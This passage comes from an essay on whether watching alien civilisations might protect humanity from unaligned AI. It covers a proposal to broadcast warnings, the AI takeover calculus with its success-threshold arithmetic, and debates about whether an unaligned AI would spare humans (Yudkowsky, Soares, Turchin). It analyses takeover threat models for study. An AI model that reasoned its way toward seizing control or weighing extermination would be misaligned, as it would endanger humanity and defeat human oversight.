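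0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0012

or 0.12%. These numbers are only illustrations, but much more hopeful ones don't help much. The table assumes that, without watchers, humans would have a 20% chance of building an AI that destroys them.

| Watchers are here | They act | They succeed | Humans fare well | Chance of rescue | Remaining risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0.12% | 19.98% |
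| 10% | 80% | 95% | 50% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% | 22% | 15.5% |

Even in the last row, where there is a 50% chance that watchers exist, more than three-quarters of the risk remains. To halve the risk, the four probabilities would have to average about 84%.

The table also leaves out the harm watchers could do if our AI were safe. Using the numbers in the first row, a power that forbids all rivals would lower our chance of disaster by about 0.02 percentage points by rescuing us from a dangerous AI, but raise it by about 0.22 points by stopping a safe one in a way that left us badly off. Such a power would make us safer overall only if it were less than about a ninth as likely to stop a safe AI as a dangerous one.

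We would need evidence that watchers are here, and of how they treat species like ours, before we could reasonably rely on them. If we found an alien probe with reliable records of a hundred civilisations that had nearly built a dangerous AI, and ninety were still flourishing, we could worry much less.

Without such records, believing in watchers gives us at least as much reason for caution as for comfort. If they would respond to a dangerous AI by destroying us, we have one more reason not to build it. If they object to every superintelligence, solving alignment wouldn't protect us from them, but we might be safe from them if we didn't build one.

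### The proposal to warn other civilisations

Miller and Turchin think we could improve our chances by broadcasting a warning. Existing transmitters, such as those NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, would repeatedly send a short digital message during quiet periods. It would warn that Earth may soon create a dangerous superintelligence, and advise listeners not to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth until they had somehow verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet.

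Miller and Turchin hope that any aliens already watching us would treat us better for having sent the message, since they might interpret silence as selfish concealment. This is possible, but sending it would take little effort and we would presumably go on building the AI, so aliens who could see this might not be impressed.

They also think the warning could make an AI slightly less likely to seize control of Earth. An AI that attempts a takeover risks being destroyed if it fails, and it should accept more risk the faster it could expand after succeeding. If other civilisations refused to run its code, it would have to expand more slowly, by ship, so success would be worth less. Suppose a successful takeover is worth twice as much to the AI as staying obedient, and failure is worth nothing. The AI should then attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 50%. If the warning makes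 success worth 1% less, the threshold rises to about 50.5%. One commenter doubted that the warning would slow an AI down and thought it might make the AI hurry.

The most interesting part of the proposal is that the recipients would treat an AI from Earth more favourably if it had treated its creators well, and we would do the same for any AI of theirs. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes something similar but harsher. Humanity would send out what it knows about alignment and promise that, if it builds an aligned superintelligence, it will "defect" against any AI that isn't aligned with its own makers. In both schemes, humans can do their part only if they survive with some control over the future. If our AI has taken over, we depend on aliens thinking the rule is worth following even though we can't reciprocate.

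Miller and Turchin accept that the warning would have drawbacks. If we later built an aligned AI, aliens might distrust everything it sent them. Most people would find the project strange, which could damage the reputation of AI safety research. Miller and Turchin are less worried about revealing our location to hostile aliens, because they think any aliens able to harm us almost certainly already know that Earth has life.

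Several commenters doubted that the message would reach anyone it could help. One pointed out that the warning helps only civilisations that can detect radio but are still foolish enough to run a stranger's code, a stage that may last a couple of centuries. The reply was that the chance of helping is extremely low, but the benefit would be enormous and the broadcast costs little. That reasoning would justify almost any cheap message, including one with the opposite advice, unless there is a reason to think this one is more likely to help than to harm.

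In the original discussion, the commenter jbash asked how much power it would take to broadcast in every direction and still be recognisable above the background noise. Defenders of the proposal replied that the beam could be aimed at promising targets, including the Andromeda galaxy, and that distant civilisations advanced enough to matter would have bigger receivers, perhaps as large as a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star. When a commenter asked for a rough calculation, the only answer was that people who study such messages probably have one.

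A rough calculation suggests that an advanced civilisation in Andromeda might be able to detect our planetary radar. Sheikh and colleagues found that telescopes like ours could detect it from 12,000 light-years away. Andromeda is about 200 times farther, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a receiver there would need about 40,000 times the collecting area. That telescope would be huge, but far smaller than a Dyson sphere. However, this estimate covers only detecting a signal, and a readable message would need more power or much more time.

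The aliens would also have to understand our message. Miller and Turchin suggest writing it in CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be readable by anyone who knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS could decipher it, and nobody in the discussion knew of a test of this. One defender preferred to start with simple pictures, encoded like an old television signal.

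The same commenter suggested consulting the public, astronomers and NASA staff before risking the AI safety movement's credibility. The answer was that somebody with a private transmitter could go ahead anyway, because people have argued about messages to aliens for decades without agreeing. This is a weak reply, because a major complaint against AI companies is that they gamble with everyone's future without asking, and a private broadcast on humanity's behalf would do the same on a smaller scale.

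Another objection was that older civilisations must already know about dangerous AI, having faced it thousands or millions of years ago. A defender suggested that they might have found AI too dangerous to build and assumed that everyone else would too. The critic found it hard to believe that every civilisation until now had done so. The warning is therefore most useful to young or distant civilisations, which are least able to help us.

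### Sparing humans in case somebody is watching

One defender answered these doubts by saying that the message is mainly for our own AI. The defender compared this to someone shouting through an open window that a man called Jack is about to kill him. The person shouting doesn't know whether there are police outside, but Jack doesn't know either, and may reconsider. The critic replied that the AI would have reason to worry about older civilisations even without a broadcast. That is a fair objection to the broadcast, but it supports the underlying idea, because the possibility of watchers might then protect us even if they don't exist.

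In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) also appeals directly to an unfriendly AI, giving it several practical reasons not to exterminate humanity.

The case for an AI sparing us is that it might give up very little by doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence would not spare us, writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that collected all the rest would lose only that share of its potential energy by leaving us our sunlight. Suppose an older power would reward it for sparing us with 1% more energy. The AI should then spare us if it puts the chance of such a reward above roughly 1 in 22 million. It would be hard to rule out hidden aliens with that much confidence.

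Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. He compares the sunlight Earth receives to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which Arnault won't give you just because he can spare it. The AI might also want the Earth's material, or worry that humans would build a rival. The aliens would have to reward sparing humans in particular. If they were about as likely to reward something incompatible with it, such as handing over the whole planet untouched by industry, the two possibilities would roughly cancel out. An AI that feared a power like Vinding's quiet expansionists would do better to stay at home, whether or not it spared us.

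Soares makes a more general objection. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating with agents who can predict what you will do, even if they have already acted and can't punish you. Several people have hoped that a superintelligence following such a theory would be kind to us. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces such hopes back to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In one version, humans promise to run simulations that reward AIs for sparing their makers, so that a real AI can't be sure it isn't in a simulation.

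Soares replies that these theories give an AI no reason to be generous to those with nothing to offer. A paperclip maximiser cooperates only when it expects to get more paperclips by doing so. Suppose we release an AI that has promised us half the universe. It has a reason to keep its promise only if we would have refused to release it if it were planning to cheat. Since we can't read its mind well enough to tell, we would release a cheating AI just the same, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips. If we could check its mind that reliably, we could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain.

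This is a strong argument against bargaining with our own AI, but it applies less directly to aliens, who might be able to check what we can't and would have something to offer. Soares accepts that friendly aliens might pay an AI for humans, but he expects the AI could satisfy them by scanning our brains before it kills us, then selling the scans, which the aliens might revive. He adds that anyone relying on this should worry that the aliens might not be kind. He is also sceptical of threats, because an AI that gave in to them would invite more. This objection applies more to a promise to "defect" than to an offer of better treatment.

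A watcher already in the solar system could reward or punish the AI directly. If the AI believed the watcher was there, it would have an ordinary reason to behave, one that doesn't depend on any unusual theory of rational choice. But if the watcher stayed hidden, the AI couldn't be sure it existed and could search for it. The longer the AI searched without success, the less protection we would get. It might spare us for a century and then decide that nobody would intervene.

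### Rule by aliens compared with rule by an unaligned AI

If humanity lost control of the future, it would matter who gained it. Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger, who helped sort the possible outcomes, have published rough guesses about how good the future would be under different rulers. Soares thinks a future shaped by humans with an aligned superintelligence would be best, followed by one shaped by humans without superintelligence, then by a random alien species, and finally by an unaligned AI. He expects a large drop in value at each step.

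Soares prefers aliens to an AI because evolution shaped them, as it shaped us. He thinks they are therefore more likely to care about something we would recognise, such as their young or their friends, while he expects an AI trained by current methods to fill space with something as pointless as paperclips. He also thinks aliens are more likely to be conscious, though he gives odds of only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced species are. He is about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. Nobody knows how to answer these questions, and Soares warns that he might revise his guesses after a few minutes' thought.

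A civilisation that stopped us from building an unaligned AI might itself be an AI. Turchin thinks that any extraterrestrials within reach most likely exist as alien AI. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with unaligned AI. If humans never built superintelligence, he would expect a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overrun us, a 30% chance that an unaligned alien AI does, and a 20% chance that we keep control. By these estimates, if we were overrun, there would be a 3 in 8 chance that another species' unaligned AI was responsible.

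Soares is also judging how good the universe would be, not whether we would live to see it. He suspects most aliens would not be happy to meet us, and that many would trade with us only because they couldn't kill us. His comparison assumes we meet them as equals, with a superintelligence of our own. A watcher that came to stop us from building our first superintelligence would meet us long before we were its equals, so we could not count on our strength to protect us.

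Soares, however, is thinking of aliens chosen at random, probably more than 100 million light-years away. Watchers already here would have chosen to spare us so far, which suggests they are gentler than average. But they would have made that choice while we were harmless, so it is much weaker evidence of what they would do once we had built something that could threaten them.
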